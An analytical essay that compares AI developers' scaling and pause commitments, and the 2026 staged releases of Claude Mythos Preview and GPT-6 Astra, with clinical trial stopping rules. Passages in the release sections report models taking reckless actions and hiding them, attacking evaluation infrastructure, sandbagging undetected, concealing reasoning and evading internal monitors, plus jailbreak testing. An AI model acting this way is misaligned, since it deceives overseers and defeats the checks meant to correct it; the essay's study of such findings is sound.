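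It is hard to tell when a model has reached the threshold for a pause. In the ideal experiment, people without deep expertise would try to make and release a real weapon, some with the model's help and some without, but nobody can run that experiment. Researchers can set similar laboratory tasks using a harmless substitute, but these are slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert play a future model and turn the conversations into quick automated tests. Most developers in 2024 simply asked models questions about chemistry and biology.

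Those questions are easier than building a weapon, so a model that fails them is probably far from the tripwire, but one that passes may or may not be close. Because of this uncertainty, Karnofsky proposes acting early, when tests suggest that the tripwire is near.

### Anthropic's pause clause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) defined catastrophic risk as harm directly caused by a model on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

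Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes how it grew. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version of the policy, from October 2024, let Anthropic lower its protections if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then have to invest heavily in persuading the US government to regulate.

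Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company to treating a model as though it had crossed a threshold unless the company could show that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it activated its third level of protections, called ASL-3, without being sure that its models needed them. The protections include programs that block dangerous requests and security against theft by non-state attackers.

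Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard that month to exclude sophisticated insiders. The company reasoned that the main danger came from many people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak would allow more easily than a theft. That may well be right, but Anthropic had to convince only its own board. In a clinical trial, an investigator who narrowed the definition of a toxicity just as patients reached the relevant dose would have to convince a regulator.

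Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in 2024 and found a few lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged that they posed minimal risk. A trial sponsor would call such lapses protocol deviations, and inspectors could check the sponsor's assessment of the risk.

By February 2026 the trigger had become hard to apply. One threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming more difficult and more subjective. The company replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

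### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) withdrew the company's promise to pause even if other developers continued. Its main argument is that the risk to society depends on every developer, so if one pauses while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Fortune (2026) quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone".

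Anthropic also blamed the tests. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available.

A third reason was that one company alone might be unable to achieve the protections for later levels. The research organisation RAND describes security against top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its later levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

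Only the collective-action argument is a reason to give up the pause. When doctors can't tell whether a drug caused a severe symptom, they usually count it against the drug. Likewise, ambiguous AI test results are a reason to set the trigger earlier or let an outsider judge. If the required security is unattainable, a pause would be very long, but that is a problem for safety only if pausing makes the world more dangerous.

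Williams and Freund describe a better argument, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because a declaration could bring expensive protections or even a pause. A drug sponsor has the same incentive, so sponsors shouldn't be the only ones who decide what counts as a toxicity.

### What Anthropic still promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most at the threshold for automated research, where Anthropic recommends that developers show that even teams backed by leading states could not use or steal their models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard unilaterally. It plans to pursue unusually ambitious security projects, monitor its internal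 AI development, examine its models for dangerous tendencies and publish what it finds.

Anthropic tracks much of its safety work in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals, most with dates. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company set its goal for internal red-teaming in February, with a deadline of 1 January 2027, and reported meeting it in October. Such goals can push a company to do difficult work, but they aren't binding, so missing one doesn't delay the next model.

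Anthropic has to explain in its Risk Reports whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. It has also promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the danger from competitors. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy normally approve these reports. Anthropic can continue despite a high risk, but if competitors' behaviour plays a major part in the case for going ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, must approve too.

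Some promises to delay remain in an appendix, and they depend on what competitors do. In these promises, "highly capable" means a model that crosses the automated-research threshold.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
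| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | Delay as needed until its own protections match or exceed theirs |
| A competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Oddly, the first promise would let Anthropic resume because a competitor had caught up, even if its own model was no safer. A drug trial resumes when investigators understand the harm or have reduced the danger. The promises also leave out the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one has weak protections. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

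### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The primer for the Carnegie Endowment describes two other frameworks as they stood in 2024. OpenAI rated models from low to critical after taking safeguards into account. It would release only those rated medium or below, and continue developing only those rated high or below. If a model reached a warning level before the protections were ready, Google DeepMind would pause development or deployment, or add protocols such as more precise tests. It did not say in advance which protections each level of danger required.

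OpenAI's April 2025 revision kept a halt at the critical level, but only until the company had specified sufficient safeguards for such a model. It also added a clause allowing OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Google DeepMind wrote more vaguely in its February 2025 version that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

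OpenAI's clause is easier to check than Google DeepMind's because of the conditions it sets. One is a public announcement, which would at least tell outsiders that the rule had changed. But in a race, each company could relax its safeguards to slightly above the level of the least careful one, and the clause would not stop that company from lowering its own again.

OpenAI came fairly close to carrying out an if-then commitment in 2026, when it halted training for two weeks over Astra. But the break-in at Hugging Face had also given it a reason to halt, and OpenAI decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough.

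### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic can point to the exception that the commitment included from the beginning. Williams and Freund accept that the commitment was always conditional, but write that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding pause and failed to correct it.

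The complaint seems fair even though the old text allowed the change. Anthropic opened the 2025 version by calling it a commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate protections, but kept the exception in a footnote. Volunteers in a drug trial would feel misled if their consent form promised a safe dose and put the exception in a footnote.

Williams and Freund initially disliked the rewrite but warmed to it. They still think dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A real pause would also have been a credible warning that might have moved governments to act, whereas an admission of high risk in a report would attract much less attention. They fear that other companies will weaken their promises without matching Anthropic's transparency.

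Their more favourable view depends largely on their judgement that Anthropic was unlikely to have paused anyway. If so, leaving the promise in the policy would have meant either breaking it later or using the exception, which would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk. They prefer an honest, weaker policy to either outcome. But they also list promises that Anthropic could easily have made without waiting for anyone else, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for models above a certain capability.

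### Whether a drug sponsor could blame its rivals

A drug company whose trial has met its stopping rule could not use a competitor's plan to test a higher dose as a reason to continue. The people at risk are in the company's own trial, and the competitor's behaviour doesn't make them any safer. But if the competitor has already given a closely related drug safely at that higher dose, the company can use those data to ask for a change to its protocol.

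The argument is stronger in AI because several companies can endanger the same people, but it doesn't hold just because rivals will continue. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe this year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6%. If one developer pauses and the others continue unchanged, that chance falls to 7.8%.

Pausing would increase the total risk only if it made the other developers more dangerous. In this example, their individual risks would have to rise from 2% to more than about 2.5%. If the company that pauses is the most careful, with a risk of 1%, a rise to more than about 2.2% would be enough.

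Anthropic does suggest how this might happen, through lost safety research and less careful companies setting the pace. Those are claims about particular competitors, and Anthropic has promised to discuss the competition in a Risk Report whenever it relies on them. The claims are also much more persuasive for some dangers than for others. Releasing a model that helps hackers adds less risk if an equally good one is already available without safeguards. But Anthropic can't use OpenAI's releases to excuse its own agents sabotaging its research.

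### The threshold Anthropic met in November

In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met its automated-research threshold. It meets the threshold if either its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI could plausibly account for a substantial part of a doubling in the pace of progress, with further acceleration likely.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the change through the documents for Anthropic's stock market listing. On 2 November, the company wrote that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it published its safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not think had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it wrote that the company had met it, basing the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than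 on what it had observed in current ones.

Declaring the threshold met based on a forecast is cautious, because a company that waits for benchmark results will notice an acceleration only after the research behind it is done. The earlier evidence was also close to the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated that the figures in Anthropic's unredacted August report implied progress at 1.97 times the earlier pace, just short of double. But most relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. Outsiders can't check the forecast behind the November decision, because Anthropic has not published it.

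News that Anthropic had "activated" part of its policy seems to refer to this declaration. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) attributes the news, which came on the eve of the company's first day of trading, to the Financial Times and also describes the change in the listing documents. "Activated" is accurate if it means that the plans attached to the threshold now apply, but it could mislead readers into expecting an automatic pause, which the policy no longer includes. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications, and on 2 December it still listed the July version as current.

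Under the 2025 policy, a similar finding would have had much greater consequences. Anthropic would have needed at least security against theft by states. It also expected to have to make a formal case that it had reduced the risk from models pursuing the wrong goals. The 2026 policy's one firmer requirement is outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a highly capable model. Even that may not apply yet, because Anthropic based its declaration on future models.

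### Three delays announced on 30 November

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei announced three separate delays, in addition to the 14-day restriction on using new models for research. CyberScoop conflated them, reporting that Anthropic was pausing the release of its latest model and would use the six weeks to strengthen the safeguards. Lotz (2026) correctly reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the six weeks apply to training the next model.

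| What Anthropic delayed | Reason | Length or condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | To improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment | At least six weeks, from November to January, and longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress |
| General release of new frontier models | Programs that detect misuse were not good enough for more capable models | Until Anthropic improves them |
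| Full internal use of one frontier model | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring and controls | No length given |

No published rule seems to have required any of these delays. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage on training, where Amodei writes that Anthropic had "recently decided" to require a higher standard for the next generation. He also writes that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic therefore set the standard at about the time it found it was falling short. Amodei doesn't mention the scaling policy in the quoted passage.

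The policy's promise to delay while Anthropic has a clear lead probably didn't apply either. It requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, but Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The declaration of 10 November may still have influenced the decision, because both concern future models and the delay is meant to improve security and alignment, as Anthropic had planned to do at that threshold.

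The delay in general release looks most like an if-then commitment, because Anthropic found that its models' abilities had outgrown its safeguards and waited. But the policy only requires these safeguards to be at least as robust as the first version of Anthropic's classifiers. The company held the new models to a higher standard, which it has not published. For internal use, the policy requires Anthropic to report on unusually risky models but not to restrict them.

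Investigators also stop trials when no rule requires it, and nobody thinks worse of them for it. A written rule matters when a company would rather continue. Anthropic's choice in November is good evidence that it will make some sacrifice for safety, but weaker evidence of what it would do if pausing might lose it the lead. The choice still went further than Mowshowitz (2026) had expected a month earlier, when he concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic would not slow frontier AI development on its own.

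Outsiders also can't tell how much the delay changes. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would spend the time on post-training, as it might have done anyway. The METR staff inside the company could help settle this if Anthropic let them compare the training schedule it had before the decision with how it uses its computers until January.

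### Scoring the commitments

This table applies the five clinical requirements to the main commitments.

| Commitment | Clear trigger | Stated action | Fixed beforehand | Applied by an outsider | Defined way to resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 to early 2026 | Partly, because tests were ambiguous | Yes, a pause | Partly, because Anthropic could amend it | No | Yes, once the protections are in place |
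| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | Partly | Only in some situations | Partly | No, though outsiders review some reports | Partly, and a lost lead can be enough |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Partly | Yes, a halt at the critical level | Partly, with an exception for rivals' conduct | No | Yes, once it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind's framework, 2024 | Partly | A hold or further protocols | Partly | No | Partly |
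| Anthropic's training delay, November 2026 | No | Yes | No | No | Partly, if Anthropic is satisfied in January |

All five fail on the same requirement. Even Anthropic's trust, which can ask for an outside review, has limited power because, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the listing documents, the founders and employees can together overrule it. A company could fix its triggers and actions much more firmly without any new science by agreeing that it can't weaken them until, say, six months after announcing the change, but it would still be judging its own results.

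### Pauses required by law

Amodei proposes that the government make that judgement. CyberScoop reports that he is open to limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research, but prefers a law that would block the training and deployment of new models until developers had safeguards to match. He thinks such pauses would encourage companies to build safer technology, presumably because doing so would let them resume sooner. Congress could authorise a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to decide when a pause was warranted.

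Such a law would largely answer the collective-action argument, since it would apply to every American developer at once. As CyberScoop describes it, the proposal is still far from a stopping rule because it doesn't specify which test results would lead to a pause or how good the safeguards would have to be. Without those details, companies would have a strong incentive to lobby the centre over each decision, and the centre might find it hard to halt a popular product on disputed evidence.

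Foreign competition also limits how long such a pause could last before companies raised the same objection again. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Amodei's reply that the United States has other ways to slow China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. This argument would justify a pause of weeks or a few months, but not obviously one lasting years.

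Other critics object to leaving the pace of AI to the companies building it. On 18 November the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI, published a statement condemning Anthropic's work towards AI that can build its own successors. According to Techkoll, the signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and the statement also calls for limits on Anthropic's political influence. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, accuses Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while presenting self-improving AI to investors as a competitive advantage.

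Amodei opposes a general halt, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He gives no test for reaching that conclusion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic is also preparing a policy framework on the pace of AI development, which it plans to complete by 15 January 2027. Drug companies comment on draft safety rules too, but the regulator writes the final version and can ignore their comments.

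Amodei would let states go further than federal law in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance with AI legislation to protect a company from negligence lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees on both points, though he considers Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate. A company that remained liable would have a reason to stop even without an official order, because a court could later ask why it had continued.

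## Two releases of 2026 compared with a trial protocol

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each built a model whose hacking skill they considered dangerous. Each company gave its model to a small group before the public and published a detailed account of the release. The accounts contain enough dates and decisions to compare the releases with the CC-3 trial stage by stage.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Early in training, Anthropic saw signs that Claude Mythos Preview would be very capable. The company spent 24 hours checking the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, before letting staff use an early version widely. It wanted assurance that the model wouldn't damage its internal systems. Anthropic had never taken this precaution before, according to its *System Card* (2026), the document on tests and safeguards that it published with the model on 7 April.

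Staff started using the model on 24 February. It was much more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best, and the improvement exceeded the company's earlier trend. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a forum post about Anthropic's system card, quotes the company as writing that staff often gave the model more access and less supervision than they had given earlier models because it was so reliable. On rare occasions it took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and early versions sometimes seemed to hide what they had done.

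A one-day review would probably miss rare failures. If one task in 10,000 goes badly wrong, a review of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of finding none of these failures.

In tests, the model found unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and worked out how to exploit them without human help. Anthropic decided not to offer it to the public and instead gave access, through Project Glasswing, to organisations that maintain important software, on condition that they use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic announced this stage 42 days after staff started using the model.

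In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the more heavily safeguarded form of a newer model, to the public. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Glasswing partners got the other form, Mythos 5. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a very broad range of biology questions sends Fable 5 users to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic also restricts research that could help rivals train frontier models, and it requires customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. Five months later, Anthropic's product page for a later version, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, still warned of risks in making models as capable as Mythos Preview generally available.

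### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

On 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, which was still in development. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this the next day, along with a pause in any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. OpenAI launched the model on 3 September, 28 days after its first conclusion.

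OpenAI staff were the first users of Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that could block internal use, followed by a period of restricted use before staff could run Astra more widely as a coding agent. OpenAI drew on this experience to build a monitor like its internal one for customers' agents. The monitor can pause or end a conversation, but it runs alongside the agent, so an agent can do harm before the monitor intervenes.

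OpenAI also searched for jailbreaks before launch. Its own testers found new ones that got the model to help with exploits, and the company added protections against them. Four outside firms found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak.

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 processors, in its largest training run so far. On 3 September, OpenAI released it to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its access programme for people who defend computer systems. Hall's *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Astra began to reach customers on Business and Pro plans a day later. Küstür's *GPT-6 Astra artık ChatGPT Plus’a geliyor* (2026) reports that OpenAI was opening access to subscribers on the $20 Plus plan by 5 September.

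Many customers thought even this was too slow. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* reports that OpenAI's chief executive apologised to paying users who were still waiting, and that the company reset their usage limits as compensation.

OpenAI restricted Astra's hacking ability more tightly than access to the model itself. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work, with wider access to follow through a tier called Daybreak Blue. One of OpenAI's tests measures how often a model completes requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, which is code that shows attackers could use a flaw. Astra completed 2.4% of these requests with ordinary safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. The older GPT-5.6 Sol completed 5% and 90%.

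On that test, a user's access tier mattered far more than which of the two models they had. The test doesn't cover the hardest attacks, where Astra is much stronger. Still, access tier is a good dose variable, and so are an agent's permissions.

OpenAI kept raising the dose after the launch. On 29 September, 26 days later, it added an appendix to the system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. These agents raised autonomy without a new model. On 5 November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a specialised model for trusted defenders. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model* that it is built on Astra.

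OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 75 days after the first Astra, and this time didn't stagger access. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the stricter cyber safeguards might get in the way of some legitimate security research.

Some early testers of GPT-6.2 may not have tried the version that customers received. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, reports that early testers complained about unproductive loops and tasks the model abandoned too soon. OpenAI believed some of them had missed last-minute improvements. A drug company that changed its formula after the first cohort would have to show that the old results still applied. The UK's AI Security Institute finished its outside safety tests four days before the release, which raises the same question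 about its results.

### The releases beside a protocol

In this table, "not shown" marks points that the companies' accounts of their release decisions leave open.

| | CC-3 trial | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| What rose | The dose, at most doubled each time | Capability, and the permissions that staff gave the model | Capability and training compute, then the autonomy of agents; with GPT-6.2, capability again |
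| First people exposed | One patient, in hospital | Staff, then selected partners | Staff, then Daybreak organisations; for GPT-6.2, all eligible subscribers and developers at once after early testing |
| Time between stages | At least 72 hours between patients in a cohort, 21 days between doses | 24-hour review before wide staff use; 42 days from staff to partners; about two months until the public got a newer model | Length of restricted staff use not shown; one day from Daybreak organisations to Business and Pro, two days to Plus |
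| Finding that would halt it | Too many dose-limiting toxicities, as defined beforehand | Failure of the 24-hour review, but pass mark not shown; for later stages, not shown | Failure of the alignment tests before staff use, but pass mark not shown; for wider public access, not shown |
| Who decided | A committee that includes the sponsor, with advice from an independent board | Anthropic, but who made the final decision to withhold the model is not shown | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of its internal Safety Advisory Group |
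| What observation changed | The next dose and the size of the cohort | Anthropic withheld the model from the public and used the findings to plan safeguards for later models | Staff use shaped the public monitor, and testing led to jailbreak fixes; effect of the two-day stage not shown |

Anthropic comes closer to the protocol on timing, and OpenAI gives a clearer account of who made the decision. Neither let an outsider decide.

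### What the first users could reveal

Anthropic chose the Glasswing partners to make the public safer, much as a hospital vaccinates its nurses before an epidemic. They weren't a cohort in the clinical sense, because Anthropic didn't choose them to find out how the public would fare. Protecting the public this way may be the best use of a model that can break into other people's computers, but it provides little evidence about what attackers would do with the same model.

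To protect against chemical and biological misuse, Anthropic normally learns from a bug bounty programme and from tracking real attackers. The company wrote that, for Mythos Preview, both would have to rely on its generally available models because the release was so unusual.

The next group received Fable 5, a newer model with safeguards designed for the public. In a trial, this would be like giving the first cohort a strong drug and the second a diluted form of a new one. The safeguards probably lowered the risk, but Anthropic had to establish that through separate tests.

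Glasswing also differed from a trial in who benefited. The first patient in a trial takes a risk to make later patients safer, whereas a Glasswing partner received a powerful tool early and could use it to protect itself.

### A wait with no result to wait for

Astra's stages outside the company were too short to work as observation windows. The CC-3 investigators wait longer between two patients at the same dose than OpenAI waited between releasing Astra to the first outside organisations and releasing it to Plus subscribers. Even with the better monitoring OpenAI installed after the Hugging Face attack, many problems with an agent's work would take more than two days to appear and reach the right person.

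The release schedule didn't depend on a result either. OpenAI's launch announcement, quoted in Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026), promised all paying ChatGPT users access "over the coming days". Neither *Path to Astra* nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) names a finding that would have stopped the expansion. The public monitor can stop a single conversation, much as a nurse can stop one patient's infusion, but it doesn't determine whether the next group of users should get access.

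OpenAI could reasonably reply that it did its observing before the launch and that the two days were only a technical rollout. In that case, the first cohort of ordinary users was everyone with a paid plan. OpenAI was also preparing the next dose before the public had received this one. It had restarted a large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, six days before the launch.

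The tests before launch were encouraging but hard to extrapolate from. In one set, OpenAI gave models some of the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack, to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. *Path to Astra* doesn't give the number of tests, so readers can't calculate how high Astra's true rate might be. Six days after launch, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

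Observation also became harder as the dose rose. OpenAI found that Astra could control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to reveal incriminating information there. Astra succeeded when researchers told it to underperform on tests without being noticed, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without alerting the internal monitors. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke security restrictions less often than its predecessor. Even so, a trial committee would hesitate to raise a dose if doing so made the blood test less reliable.

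### A harm that the policy did not list

Anthropic's scaling policy would have allowed a general release of Mythos Preview, according to a footnote in the system card. The card assesses four dangers under the policy: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by misaligned models, and automated research. It concludes that catastrophic risk from all of them remained low. Anthropic kept the model from the public because of the danger of hacking, which wasn't one of the four.

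The CC-3 protocol is less likely to have such a gap, because a severe harm that nobody predicted still counts unless it falls under a listed exception. An AI policy that starts with a list of dangers covers only the dangers its writers thought of. Anthropic noticed the problem and held the model back, which is to its credit, but a company under more commercial pressure could have followed the same policy and released it.

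OpenAI's framework did list hacking, and the Critical rating triggered stronger safeguards and delays. Yet OpenAI released Astra to the public within a month, while Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public although no rule required it to. This doesn't prove that OpenAI was less careful, since it had five more months to develop safeguards and reported that Astra refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreak attempts in its tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But outsiders can't tell how much of the difference between the two decisions came from the safeguards and how much from the companies' willingness to accept risk.

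### The Glasswing Standard

*Proposal: The Glasswing Standard*, a forum post, suggests making this kind of early access a general rule. In the first phase, the major AI companies and the government would agree on a standard group of organisations to receive each new model before the public. Each organisation would regularly publish a report on whether it considered the model safe, by its own definition of safety. The reports would be advisory, but over time they would show whose judgement was reliable.

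The second phase would give the process more force. Companies might still make the final decision at first, while governments built their own approval procedures. Later, a release might need the support of a large majority of the early users. Under the proposal, a safe model would become recognisable as bug reports became rare and testers stopped finding dangerous abilities. In the comments below the post, its author suggests two to three months of exclusive access.

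Both releases lacked outside judgements published before the public is exposed, and a result to wait for. This would supply them. Bug reports are an imperfect stopping rule, because partners may stop filing them when they lose interest as well as when they run out of flaws to report. The author also says that the plan deals with ordinary harms such as hacking and wouldn't slow frontier development.

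The strongest objection, which a commenter makes, is that the rule would concentrate power. Somebody has to decide who is trustworthy, and that will favour large, established organisations and whoever they vouch for. Governments and contractors that break into computers would pass the vetting, but many of their targets would not. Skilled attackers would work hard to get access, while a small charity trying to protect its network might not have time to apply. The commenter suspects that most of any safety benefit would come simply from fewer people using the model.

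The author replies that a few months is a small advantage, that companies can watch how the early users work, and that the membership could rotate. The commenter doubts that rotation would help much, because the candidates would all be similar organisations with similar interests.

The pace of releases supports the commenter's argument. OpenAI released its two Astra models 75 days apart, so exclusive access of 60 to 90 days would last 80% to 120% of that interval. With 90 days, the group's members would already have the next model when the public received the current one, and would stay a generation ahead indefinitely.

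The commenter accepts that the concern would shrink somewhat if the public eventually received the same abilities as the early users, and asks whether the author would commit to that. But a developer that promised this couldn't restrict the public version after a dangerous finding, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The proposal could instead limit early users' advantage by opening membership to small organisations, paying for their vetting, and requiring partners to share fixes with everyone who runs the affected software.
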